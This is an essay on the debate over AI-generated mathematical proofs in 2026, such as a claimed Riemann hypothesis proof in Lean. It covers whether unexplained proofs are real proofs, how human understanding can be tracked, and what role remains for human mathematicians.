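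A label that marks only whether people understand a result is too coarse. In early December 2026, experts could explain how the Riemann hypothesis follows from a certain bound, but apparently nobody could fully explain the bound. A list of the steps people can explain would be more useful. Authors also have an interest in claiming to understand their results, and Messeri and Crockett warn that scientists may sincerely overestimate how well they understand them. Heidari and Mohseni rely on reviewers and examiners to catch false claims by questioning people, but this takes experts' time, so it would be practical only for the most important findings.

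Weinreich (2026) proposes in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* that any mathematician who demonstrates an author's level of understanding of a paper could claim co-ownership of it, even after publication. Journals would decide what counts as a demonstration. This could improve the label, because readers could use the list of co-owners to find someone to ask about a result and to see when the last person who understood it had retired.

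Heidari and Mohseni suggest using the gap between verified and understood findings as one indicator of how dependent a field is on AI. This indicator needs careful interpretation, because the gap can widen even as people understand more. Suppose people understand all 10,000 results in a field, and AI adds 2,000 verified results a year, of which people can explain 500. After ten years, people understand 5,000 more results than before, but only half of the field's 30,000. Understanding would have been lost if fewer people could still explain the original 10,000.

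### What a proof is for

Some philosophers think that a formal proof nobody can follow lacks something a proof should have. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, point out that for most of history a person could prove a new theorem only by grasping the ideas that make it true. Other mathematicians could then learn those ideas and build on them. They could also, in principle, check the proof themselves, so they didn't have to take anyone's word that the theorem was true. De Toffoli and Duede argue that proofs could serve these purposes only if people could understand and share them.

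The opposing definition goes back to David Hilbert. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates it as the view that a proof simply is a formal proof. This definition does not require a reader, so Alpöge's Lean code can qualify even if nobody ever follows it.

De Toffoli and Duede are persuasive about what mathematicians want from a proof, but "empty" is too strong for a result that settled hundreds of theorems that had assumed it. A mathematician with a big enough computer can also rerun Lean's check herself. She then relies on a program that many people have tested, the kind of reliance Ortmann defends, but she gains no idea she could use on another problem.

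A formal proof and a written proof of the same result can also fail to match, as they did for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026) points out that a Lean proof that there are infinitely many primes is no evidence for a faulty written argument with the same conclusion. One common faulty argument is to multiply all the primes up to the supposed largest, add 1 and conclude that the result is prime. For the primes up to 13 this gives 30,031, which is 59 × 509. The correct argument claims only that the result has a prime factor missing from the list. A student who trusted the written version because Lean had accepted the theorem would wrongly learn that numbers made this way are always prime.

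In 1999, the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that answers "true" or "false" to any mathematical question. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, uses the story to explain what mathematicians would lose if they asked the machine instead of proving theorems. Proofs contain methods, distinctions and links to other problems, which is why people look for new proofs of theorems they already know. Enayat adds that current AI, unlike Rav's machine, supplies proofs from which people may learn. However, he expects certified proofs to multiply much faster than understanding.

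### The case for welcoming unexplained results

Alpöge wrote in his announcement that it was natural to feel the proof was an end, but he hoped it was instead "one dawn across science of something far greater". *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026) quotes this hope and compares the passage with the novelist Ayn Rand's exalted account of watching the Apollo 11 launch. The comparison is imperfect because Rand admired the launch as something people had planned and controlled, while Alpöge wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end.

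A better reason to welcome such results is that they can start new research. Georgescu describes a 1953 experiment in which Enrico Fermi, John Pasta, Stanislaw Ulam and Mary Tsingou used an early computer to simulate a chain of masses joined by slightly irregular springs. They expected the energy to spread evenly along the chain. Instead, it spread out, returned to where it had started, and spread out again. Attempts to understand this behaviour contributed to chaos theory and to the discovery of solitons, which are waves that keep their shape as they travel.

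Evans and Duede, in *After science*, worry that people may stop making such attempts. They argue that human control of nature is beginning to outpace understanding of it. In the past, curiosity led scientists to seek understanding, which often brought control as well. If AI supplies the control directly, whole areas of science may produce less understanding, and scientists may become less curious and engaged. The 1953 result attracted attention because it surprised the physicists, but an engineer who gets a good alloy every time she asks for one has little to surprise her.

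The rush to explain the Jacobian counterexample suggests that people are still curious, at least about famous problems. It is weaker evidence that they would be curious about routine results, such as the ten-thousandth new alloy. Evans and Duede conclude that successful science after this change would have to rely increasingly on human curiosity.

### What mathematicians said in 2026

Mathematicians had begun to discuss these questions before the largest results arrived. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop in Leiden in September 2025. Some participants hoped computers would free them from tedious proofs, while others thought the tedious parts might be essential to the craft. Commelin and colleagues warn that "means reshape ends", because people may come to value the problems that machines can solve. They ask whether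 discovery will then mean producing a formal proof, posing an important conjecture or finding an explanation.

A working group from the same workshop wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2 June 2026). The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. The declaration distinguishes the certainty that proofs provide from the understanding they provide, and warns that automation could cause broader understanding of the field to be "permanently lost". It asks that human authors keep credit and responsibility, and suggests that organisations might require human descriptions of the central arguments in automated proofs. A journal with that rule could have declined the Riemann proof in November even if its editors had no doubt that it was correct.

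Weinreich goes further and argues for total opposition to AI in mathematics. His essay begins with Ronnie Cheng, who finished a paper, withheld it and gave the same problem to an AI system called Danus. Danus found an equivalent proof and wrote its own paper. Weinreich thinks writing a paper is an irreplaceable part of coming to understand an argument, so a mathematician who lets AI write it loses the main benefit.

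Weinreich also doubts that explaining AI's proofs can replace finding them, because AI helps to write the explanations too, as it did for Tao's post on the Jacobian map. He compares people who explain proofs this way to a chess novice who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure to win one game or draw both, but only relays the grandmasters' moves. The comparison fits someone who passes on an explanation without being able to answer questions about it, but not Tao, who could say which parts of the construction still lacked a satisfactory explanation.

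OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement in September turned the discussion into organised action. Weinreich records that more than 100 mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics the next day. Two days after that, a group of Fields medallists issued a statement describing a "severe misalignment" between AI companies and mathematicians. By late September, 8,000 people had endorsed it. These groups are also concerned about jobs, credit and the power of companies.

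After the Riemann proof, Kevin Buzzard remarked, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," a comment quoted in McBurnett (2026), *After the heroes*. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided by 4 December whether to award its million-dollar prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era", according to Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

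### The long-term role of human scientists

Each position implies a different future for human scientists, and different things could bring that future to an end:

| Position | What human scientists would do | What could end this role |
|---|---|---|
| Heidari and Mohseni | Choose questions, explain and challenge findings, and train successors | Institutions that reward only speed and volume |
| De Toffoli and Duede | Develop and share proofs that people can follow | AI that writes clearer proofs, which would leave people mainly as readers |
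| Ortmann and Durán | Establish which systems are reliable, and for what | AI that can do this testing, once people have found it reliable |
| Evans and Duede | Supply the curiosity behind new questions | AI with effective curiosity of its own |
| *Leiden Declaration* | Direct research and answer for its results | Dependence on companies that set the priorities |
| Weinreich | Do mathematics without AI | Funders who will not pay for slower work |
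| Alpöge's way of working | Guide a system that does much of the proving | A system that needs no guide |

People are useful for guiding a system and testing its reliability only as long as they do these tasks well enough, so a superior AI scientist might eventually take over both. The role Heidari and Mohseni describe is more secure because it does not require people to outperform the machine. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026) similarly describes mathematics as a conversation that has lasted for millennia, with long silences while people digest what others have said. People can have reason to take part in that conversation even if AI systems are better at mathematics.

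Human mathematics would still need funding. Chess grandmasters make a living decades after computers began to beat them, partly because people enjoy watching them play. Few people would pay to watch a number theorist work, so public funding for human mathematics would probably depend on what mathematicians do for others by teaching, checking machines' claims and explaining those claims to the people who have to decide how to use them.
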